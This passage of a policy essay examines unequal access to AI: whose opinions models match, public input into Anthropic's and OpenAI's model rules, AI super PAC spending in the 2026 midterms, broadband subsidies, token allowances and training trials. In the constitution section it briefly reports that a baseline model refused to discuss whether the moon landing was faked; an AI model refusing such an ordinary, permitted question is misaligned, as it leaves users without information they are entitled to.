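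The raters may explain the shift. Text-davinci-003 and related models were closest to groups that resemble the people OpenAI had hired to rate an earlier model, mostly young people with college degrees. Santurkar and colleagues couldn't confirm this, because OpenAI hadn't published the data behind its commercial models. Hired raters are not customers, so even a confirmed link would show only that the people who give feedback influence the model.

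Those models are long obsolete. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, against the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each and always in English, and took its most common answer. They then left out eight questions that at least one model wouldn't answer. The match between one person and one model on one question is:

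match = 1 − |*a* − *m*| / *R*

Here *a* is the person's answer, *m* is the model's and *R* is the number of options. If a person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the match is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs matched the models more closely. The widest economic gap was between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income. It was 0.0385, or about a fifth of a point on a five-point question. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was more than twice as large, at 0.0896.

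The economic gap may partly reflect differences between countries, since the comparison pools all 30 and Bulgarians are presumably more likely than Swedes to struggle on their income. It may also partly reflect religion. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than the religious groups that matched least closely, and Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples could explain such differences. A poor person with liberal views might therefore match the models quite well.

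People who spent the least time online and people who spent the most both matched the models better than those in between. Wightman and colleagues find the result for the heaviest users unsurprising, because heavy users probably wrote more of the training text. The researchers have no explanation for the result for the lightest users, who should match worst if access to technology gives people influence over models.

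A model can score high without representing people well. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.745, and tended to choose the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle one scores 0.76 because it is within two options of everyone, even though it matches only a fifth of them. A model that always picks an extreme scores 0.6.

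There is therefore decent evidence that the opinions current models express are slightly closer to those of better-off Europeans. It is less clear how much this matters to users. Santurkar and colleagues warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not carry over to ordinary conversation, and a person who asks which form to fill in doesn't necessarily get a worse answer because the model's answers about marriage differ from hers.

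### Asking the public

AI companies could correct such differences by asking a cross-section of the public how their models should behave. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they produced a public version:

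1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own. They cast 38,252 votes in total.
3. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275, and kept those with the broadest support.
4. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same.

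The sample included people on low incomes but left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had given poor-quality data in a pilot. The argument is about the exclusion of these same people, who are also more likely to be poor.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule.

 The point, from *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is only partly right, because Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups by how they voted and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

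score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included, calculated by multiplying the agreement rates of the two groups of participants. Suppose two-thirds of participants are in group A and a third in group B, and that 95% of A and 50% of B agree with a statement. It has 80% support overall but scores only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.5), so it is excluded. This method protects a minority that votes as a group, but not a social class whose members are spread evenly across both groups. If the poorest tenth of participants were spread this way and all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, it would score 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) and be included.

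The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The model was experimental, but Anthropic later added one principle from the research, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

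Anthropic relied more on experts for the constitution it published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that the company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. People can't easily object to principles they don't understand. Yuval Shany, a law professor quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that if Anthropic thought the document too hard for the public, it should have written a version that suited them.

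For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A third lived in the United States. All had to read English, which in Mexico or India favours people with more schooling. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

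OpenAI adopted some of the changes that came out of these disagreements, postponed others and rejected the rest. It chose the prompts, its staff made the final decisions, and it didn't check the final proposals with participants. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of feedback. In both exercises, some ordinary people had a say, but the company didn't have to accept their views.

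### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

A few people have far more influence over elections through their money than through their votes. In the United States, super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The main pro-industry network, Leading the Future, wants a single federal AI law to override state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the network received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together. A million people would each have to give $25 to match any one of these gifts.

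Participation was therefore extremely unequal, but the donors didn't get the results they wanted in November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called by the next morning.

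Competitive races are a better test of political spending than overall win rates. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that the crypto industry's main super PAC could claim a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About two-thirds of the $250 million in White's totals came from crypto groups, so the totals are only a rough guide to how AI industry money did.

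The industry did better in at least one primary, where Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York, lost. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to figures from The Intercept in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores thinks the spending drew attention to AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. By late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

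The November results are weak evidence that money doesn't matter in elections. Democrats won almost everywhere, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local contests. In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but people readily call an issue important when a pollster names it. The better-funded side also did better, as would be expected if money matters. Gage counts $44.4 million from groups that want more safety or oppose the industry's power, and $27.9 million from pro-industry super PACs.

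Money can also influence politicians without winning elections. White argues that much of the super PACs' power over Congress comes from fear of what they could spend, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October. Companies can also pay lobbyists to spend months on one clause of a bill that few voters will read. A tenant harmed by screening software probably won't know that the clause exists.

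### People who don't use AI still vote

The main objection to this argument is that nobody needs an AI subscription to vote. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so they could outvote users if the two groups disagreed. That depends on turnout, however. If 51% of adults are non-users, and 50% of them vote compared with 70% of users, non-users make up only 43% of voters. But many non-users are over 65, an age group that votes at high rates, so their actual share may well be higher.

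Votes on data centres are the best evidence for this objection. Residents live with the noise, the building work and perhaps higher electricity bills, whether or not they use AI. According to Gage, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November 2026, across ten states. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres also influenced some key races. Hashim writes that Goldman Sachs told investors temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. People had this effect on the industry without using AI or outspending anyone.

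These tallies don't include the incomes of the places that voted. If richer towns block data centres and developers move to poorer ones that need the tax revenue, local votes could shift the burden onto poor people. Data centres are also unusually easy to vote on, because everyone can see the building and the question has a yes-or-no answer. Voters will hardly ever get to decide whether a welfare agency buys a fraud-detection model.

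Governments also make many rules on behalf of people who don't use AI, such as rules against discrimination in hiring or lending. The victims of the Dutch benefits affair and Robodebt won compensation without needing any skill with AI, though it came years after the harm.

### Do users and non-users want different rules?

Survey evidence on regulation gives little support to the fourth step of the argument, that people with better access want different things. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, including people who don't use AI. Of all respondents, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Among the 6% who used AI every day both at work and in private, 74% did. These heavy users were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, yet they wanted almost the same amount of government involvement as everyone else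 in each of eight areas, such as privacy and child safety. Education also made little difference on most questions.

A government that listened only to heavy users would therefore reach about the same conclusion on whether to regulate. It might go wrong on how fast AI should develop, because heavy users were much less likely to want a slowdown. It might also underestimate fears about work:

| Group | Worried about AI taking jobs |
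|---|---|
| People who use AI at work every day | 54% |
| All Americans surveyed | 64% |
| People who don't use AI | 70% |

Americans with postgraduate degrees, the group most likely to use AI, were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about job losses than those with a high school education or less. A politician who heard mainly from people with postgraduate degrees could end up more worried about jobs than the average voter.

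The survey took place online, so it missed people without internet access, and the researchers weighted it by education but not by income. People who agree that the government should be involved may also disagree about what it should do. A freelance designer may want compensation for work that AI companies trained on, while a warehouse worker may want limits on software that tracks her speed.

Most people doubt that the government and AI companies will handle AI well. In an Anthropic survey, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and that about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

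Distrust of the government seems to depend partly on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. These figures measure expectations, not whether the rules favour people with better access. Testing that would require comparing what each group wants with what legislatures pass.

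### Who takes part in international talks

Voting in national elections doesn't help people whose country has little influence over AI. In July 2026 a UN panel warned that the rapid and uneven spread of AI could worsen global inequality, and proposed a shared framework for developing AI responsibly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

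Many poorer countries have had no part in writing international frameworks for AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mostly in the developing world, had joined none. Talks at the UN are open to every member state. But most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so an agreement the US rejects would not cover much of the industry, however many other countries sign it.

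Seats at the talks also go to governments, which may not speak for their poorer citizens. Tanzania's delegates probably belong to the small professional class that already uses AI there. They may push for cheaper chips and models that work better in Swahili. These could eventually help a farmer, but she might have asked for reliable electricity first.

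## Remedies and the evidence for them

The right remedy depends on what keeps people from using AI, which may be a lack of connection, money, skill or interest. A free AI subscription does not help a household without internet access, and a faster connection does little for someone whose employer blocks chatbots. Governments have put much more effort into improving connections than into removing the other barriers.

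### Subsidies for internet access

The largest American effort to make internet access affordable was the Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP), which began in January 2022. It took up to $30 a month off the bill for a home or mobile connection. Households qualified if their income was at most twice the federal poverty line or if a member received certain benefits. About 23 million households enrolled before the $14.2 billion Congress provided ran out in 2024.

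Many households that received the $30 monthly internet subsidy were already online. *Expanded High-Speed Broadband Internet Access at Home and Student Achievement* (Pardo, Schachner and colleagues, 2026) cites a government survey in which 22% of recipients had no internet at home before the subsidy and another 25% had only a mobile plan. The government therefore paid about $136 a month for each household that had been offline (30 / 0.22). The cost per household that the subsidy brought online was higher, because some would have subscribed anyway. *Broadband Subsidy Programs Help Deliver Affordable Internet Access* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2023) reports that more than 102,000 low-income households in California signed up for one cheap plan, but that researchers estimated only 19% did so because of the plan and its marketing.

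Galperin, Bar and Chavez Penate (2025), in *Can affordable internet increase employment opportunities for low-income workers*, estimated the ACP's effects from census surveys. They compared how much things changed for people who qualified and for people in the same area who didn't:

effect = (change among eligible people) − (change among ineligible people)

The employment analysis included only people aged 25 to 54 with incomes between 175% and 225% of the poverty line, to make the two groups similar.

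| Outcome | Average among eligible people | Estimated effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any internet at home | 87.2% | +4.7 |
| Fixed high-speed internet at home | 77.1% | +1.0 |
| Women in work | 71.3% | +1.0 |
| Men in work | 83.6% | 0.0 |

The effect on fixed connections was small partly because about 56% of recipients used the subsidy for mobile service. This small effect makes the employment result harder to believe. Galperin and colleagues think the subsidy helped women work from home, which usually requires a good fixed connection. But if fixed connections rose by only one percentage point, nearly every woman who gained one would have had to find or keep a job because of it. The subsidy may also have helped people keep or upgrade a connection they already had, which would make the result more plausible.

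Galperin and colleagues calculate that 180,000 more women in work, at $34,600 each, would earn a total of $6.2 billion a year, slightly more than the programme's annual cost of about $6 billion. Given the margin of error on the employment effect alone, the total could be roughly $2.9 billion to $9.5 billion. The calculation also applies an effect measured only near the income limit to about 19 million women, many of them much poorer, and it counts all the added pay as a benefit without subtracting costs such as childcare.

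The consultancy Brattle Group made a much larger estimate, putting the savings from remote medical visits at about $29 billion, according to Community Networks' *Affordable Broadband Subsidy Boosts Jobs, Especially for Women, New Study Shows*. Brattle assumed that a remote visit costs 23% less than one in person. If the $29 billion is an annual figure and comes only from that difference, remote visits would have to replace about $126 billion of in-person visits a year, or $5,500 per enrolled household. That seems far too high, especially since most of these households were already online.

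The evidence on children is less encouraging. Pardo and colleagues compared 7,825 school districts between 2022 and 2024. When the share of eligible households using the subsidy doubled, disadvantaged pupils' scores fell by 0.02 standard deviations in maths and 0.05 in reading, or 3% and 8% of the gap between them and other pupils. Other pupils' scores didn't show the same pattern, so it is less likely that something else was lowering results across the district.

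These effects are small, and the study can't show what caused them. Games and videos may have replaced homework. Pardo and colleagues also mention cheating, which generative AI makes easier. An earlier randomised trial in Peru gave poor pupils laptops and home internet and found no measurable effect on reading or maths. A home connection may be necessary for learning with AI, but this evidence doesn't suggest that the connection alone will improve grades.

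The best argument for a subsidy like the ACP may be that it keeps people online. Up to 40% of low-income American households lose their connection from time to time, according to research cited by Galperin and colleagues. A count of new subscribers leaves out people who would have lost their connection without the subsidy. In a survey described in the Benton Institute's *How the End of the Affordable Connectivity Program is Hurting Low-Income Households*, half of enrolled households said they would cancel or downgrade their service when the money ended. The true share may have been lower, since people don't always do what they say they will.

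How a scheme reaches people also matters. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Closing the Digital Divide With the Affordable Connectivity Program* (2023) reports that cheap plans alone did not raise adoption in California, but that state policies combining them with outreach and with rules on speed and coverage raised it by 9.4%.

### Federal money in 2026

Congress hasn't replaced the ACP. In 2021 it provided $42 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which mainly builds networks in places without them. About $20 billion of this was still on hold in June 2026 pending new guidance, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). At the ACP's annual cost, $20 billion would pay for a similar subsidy for more than three years.

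The law also allows states to spend BEAD money on affordability and digital skills, but New America reports that NTIA, which runs the programme, has cast doubt on whether they may. In September NTIA announced another round of construction grants from the unused money (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to hear how they could use the rest (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). By mid-November they had lists of places that might qualify for the new round and about three months to settle challenges to the lists (Neenan, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026).

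The think tank ITIF wants Congress to move money from network construction to a narrower successor to the Affordable Connectivity Program. *A Blueprint for Broadband Affordability* (2025) argues that networks already reach the whole country and that the main problem is that people don't subscribe. The argument is too strong for parts of rural America, as the demand for another construction round suggests. But for a poor household in a city with several providers, help with the bill is clearly more useful than more construction.

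A separate law, the Digital Equity Act, set aside $2.75 billion for digital skills and access. The Trump administration stopped the grants in 2025. In July 2026, in *National Digital Inclusion Alliance v. Trump*, a federal judge ruled that the president can't cancel a programme that Congress created. He also ruled that the government can't use race to decide who gets the money, and removed that criterion from the law.

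The government agreed to take new applications for the competitive grants in December 2026. Neenan (2026), in *NTIA ‘On Track’ for December Digital Equity Funding Round*, reported in late October that the government was on schedule. According to KFF Health News' *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars*, the charity that sued must reapply for its award of nearly $26 million, and the future of separate grants to states is unresolved. Meanwhile, a Pennsylvania charity that gives refurbished computers to families has cut staff.

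### A public token allowance

In Tech Policy Press, Kevin Frazier proposes that Congress pay for Americans' use of AI. The Treasury would run an AI Access Fund and buy tokens in bulk from certified companies. Every American would get a monthly allowance to spend on any certified model. Frazier prefers this to "Universal Basic Compute", OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's idea of giving everyone a share of one OpenAI model, because his own plan would let people leave a company they disliked.

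Frazier doesn't give an amount. If it were worth $20 a month, about the price of an ordinary subscription, the cost would depend mostly on who received it:

| Who receives it | Monthly value | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million low-income households | $20 | $7.2 billion |
| All 260 million or so American adults | $20 | $62 billion |
| 10,000 legal-aid and benefits advisers | $200 | $24 million |

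Frazier suggests getting the money from either a charge on the revenue of large AI companies or part of the Universal Service Fund, which uses fees on phone bills to support phone and internet access. AI companies would probably pass some of the charge on to their customers, including people who earn slightly too much for a means-tested allowance. The Universal Service Fund distributes roughly $8 billion a year, so even the $7.2 billion version would use most of it. That would make little sense, because it would cut support for the connections people need to use their tokens.

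One advantage of a token allowance over the ACP is that little of the money would replace what people already spend, since few poor households pay for AI now. But it might not change much, because $20 at OpenAI's prices buys about four large tasks with its top model or more than 400 with its small one, and free users already get a decent model for everyday questions. No trial has tested whether a token allowance makes poor people better off.

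The government would also have to choose whether to fix the allowance in dollars or in tokens. If prices keep falling about 13-fold a year, a token allowance that costs $7.2 billion in one year would cost about $550 million the next, but recipients would fall further behind people who keep spending the same amount. A fixed $20 allowance would let recipients keep pace with ordinary subscribers, but it would cost the full $7.2 billion every year.

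The alternative is to do nothing. Free plans cost taxpayers nothing and got much better in 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that token prices had fallen sharply in recent months. Free plans are probably good enough for simple questions, but companies can cut them back whenever they like, and free users still have little access to agents.

The argument for public money is stronger where a poor person faces an opponent with better AI, as in an eviction case. Even then, paying for advisers (last row of the table) may be better than giving everyone tokens, because it costs much less and an adviser can check the AI's answers. But it would not help people who never reach an adviser, and many legal-aid offices already turn clients away.

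### Deals that give people paid AI

Some governments and universities have bought or arranged access to AI for whole groups of people. In February 2025 Estonia announced that it would give secondary pupils a version of ChatGPT designed for education, starting with about 20,000 in the tenth and eleventh grades. Because the offer covers everyone in a year group, poorer pupils don't have to apply or prove that they are poor. That year California State University bought ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. It agreed to pay about $17 million for 18 months, or less than $2 a month per person.

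At that price, an allowance for 30 million people would cost about $650 million a year. A government might have to pay more per person. The university's price covers many people who rarely use the service, and AI companies want students as users because they may become paying customers later.

AI companies also make their own offers to whole countries. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving people in India a free year of Go, its cheapest paid plan. An offer like this costs the government nothing, but it reaches only people who are already online, and the company decides whether to renew it.

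The Estonian and Californian announcements reported how many people would have access, but not who uses it. If 90% of richer students and 50% of poorer ones used a free licence, the university could truthfully report equal access despite a 40-point gap in use. The Argentine experiment is mildly reassuring, since use was nearly equal there once everyone had the tool and a task that called for it. Any government that signs such a deal should publish use by family income. This costs little, and without it nobody can tell whether the deal has reduced inequality.

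### Should governments run their own AI?

These schemes send public money to a few companies. Once a school system has built its lessons around one chatbot, switching is expensive, and the company can raise its price or change what the product does. Frazier's rule that people can spend tokens with any certified company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if only three or four companies have good models.

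A government could run an open-weight model itself, or train one as Switzerland has done. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters.

Running a model of that size for the public would be fairly cheap. Suppose 30 million households each exchange 20,000 tokens a day with it, enough for several long conversations. The number of operations is twice the parameters times the tokens:

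2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹¹) = 8.4 × 10²² a day

At 40% of top speed, this would require about 2,400 H100 chips, which would cost about $53 million a year to rent. The real cost could easily be ten times as high, because chatbots use chips less efficiently than that and most people ask their questions at the same times of day. But even $530 million is far below $7.2 billion. The government systems in America's shared research programme have too few chips for this, and scientists are already using them.

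The main objection is that hardly anyone would switch to a public chatbot that gives worse answers than the free version of ChatGPT. Privacy might persuade some people to switch if the service carried no advertising and kept no records. But a benefit claimant could reasonably hesitate to ask a government chatbot about her own claim, particularly after Robodebt. Americans trust independent experts much more than the government or AI companies to make decisions about AI, so a university or a library network might be a better operator.

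A public service could also supplement commercial ones, giving schools and charities an alternative if a company raises its prices and serving languages that companies neglect. That seems a more realistic aim than competing with the best models.

### Training and information

Information is the cheapest remedy, but one large trial suggests that it does little by itself. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, such as teaching and accounting, to take a survey for *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), and about 18,000 completed it. The researchers told a random group of them how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks. Two weeks later, this group still had a higher opinion of ChatGPT's abilities than the other workers did, but used it no more.

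Humlum and Vestergaard also asked people why they didn't plan to use ChatGPT for tasks they thought it could do in half the time. About 42% said they needed training, and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% feared losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology.

These answers may overstate the need for training. People who had tried ChatGPT gave this reason less often, so some of the others may only have needed ten minutes with it. The trial took place in late 2023 and early 2024, when employers were more cautious, and two weeks is a short time to change a habit. Almost all the workers had already heard of ChatGPT, so information might do more for the fifth of lower-income Americans who have heard nothing about chatbots.

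In the Danish survey, 82% of financial advisers who saw large time savings faced some obstacle to using ChatGPT, compared with 35% of software developers. If employers' restrictions are the obstacle, the remedy is clear rules from the employer, which would cost very little, rather than a public campaign aimed at workers. Some restrictions protect customers' data, however, and in those cases the employer would have to pay for a secure service.

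Guidance on how to use AI has produced better results, at least in small trials. Contractor and Reyes describe one in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured guide to prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a later test without AI than those who had only lecture slides. Those who used AI without the guide scored 0.09 higher. With about 30 students in each group, both figures could be off by half a standard deviation. Still, a written guide costs almost nothing to copy, so larger trials in poorer schools and colleges would be worth funding.

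Workplace programmes usually combine training with access. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* describes a pilot at North Carolina's transport department.

A 2026 study describes a pilot in which employees had to take a one- to two-hour course before they could use Microsoft's AI tools. Weekly sessions then covered tasks such as summarising emails and drafting documents. For someone paid $25 an hour, the course costs the employer at most $50 in wages, less than three months of a $20 monthly subscription. But nobody got the tools without the course, so the pilot can't show how much the training added.

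Libraries and charities offer more personal help through "digital navigators", who teach people to do things online. KFF Health News describes navigators in western Ohio who help unemployed and homeless people look for jobs and housing, and teach older people at ten rural senior centres to pay bills and arrange medical care. They reach people an online course would miss. The evidence for navigators is mostly anecdotal, apart from the Californian finding that outreach made cheap internet plans more effective. A programme with more applicants than places could allocate places by lottery and check a year later whether those who got one were doing better than those who didn't.

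### Is subsidy the wrong tool?

Ford and Ford argue that subsidies for devices and internet service don't address what holds back AI use, because education predicts use well and income seems to matter only above $50,000.

This is a fairly good argument against subsidising chatbots just to get more people to try them, because free plans already exist. It is a weaker argument against subsidising connections, because the online survey probably missed many of the people who would benefit. It is also little help in judging subsidies for better AI, because the survey did not distinguish free from paid use.

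Even if education mattered much more than income, it wouldn't follow that training works better than a subsidy. A two-hour course doesn't give anyone a degree, or the office job that often comes with one. To choose between remedies, a government needs to know what each one achieves for its cost:

cost per extra user = cost per person offered help / rise in the share who use AI

If a $240 subscription raised use by 4 percentage points and a $50 course raised it by 2, the subscription would cost $6,000 per extra user and the course $2,500. If the course raised use by only half a point, it would cost $10,000 per extra user, and the subscription would be the better choice. These numbers are invented, and a regression on income and education cannot supply the real ones. The Phoenix Center, which published Ford and Ford's argument, found earlier that federal subsidies had some effect on broadband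 adoption, although education also predicts adoption.

The remedies may also work better together. A course is of little use to someone who can't afford to get online afterwards, and the Californian plans needed outreach to have an effect. A trial could offer some people a subscription, some a course, some both and some neither, and measure whether they used AI and what they achieved.

### People who have decided against AI

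Ford and Ford think awareness campaigns are unlikely to move people who have opted out of AI, and that outreach should target those who have never had a reason to try it. The Danish survey suggests that this second group will also be hard to persuade. Even for tasks they thought ChatGPT could do in half the time, people who had never used it planned to use it in only 3.3% of cases.

A government could justify pressing people to use AI if their refusal harmed others, as refusing a vaccine can, but it is hard to see how refusing AI would. More use is also not always good for the user, judging by the Chinese pupils who finished their homework faster but did worse in exams. Ford and Ford accept this and argue that schools may sometimes need to limit AI use. If a government set a target for the share of the population that uses AI, a pupil who used it to copy an essay would count towards meeting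 the target.

The case for leaving people alone is weaker when they refuse to use AI because of a bad experience, a lack of money or fear of looking foolish. Offering help without pressure deals with this reasonably well, because people who object on principle can turn it down. Teleworkers opt out more often than others, and Ford and Ford suspect that some of them resent having AI imposed on them at work. A say in how their employer uses it would probably help them more than a course.

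Refusing AI is only a real choice if people can manage without it. If a benefits office replaces its phone line with a chatbot, a claimant who distrusts chatbots has to use one or lose money. Keeping a phone line and a staffed counter costs more per enquiry, but it also serves people who are offline, people who can't read well and people whose problem the chatbot has misidentified.
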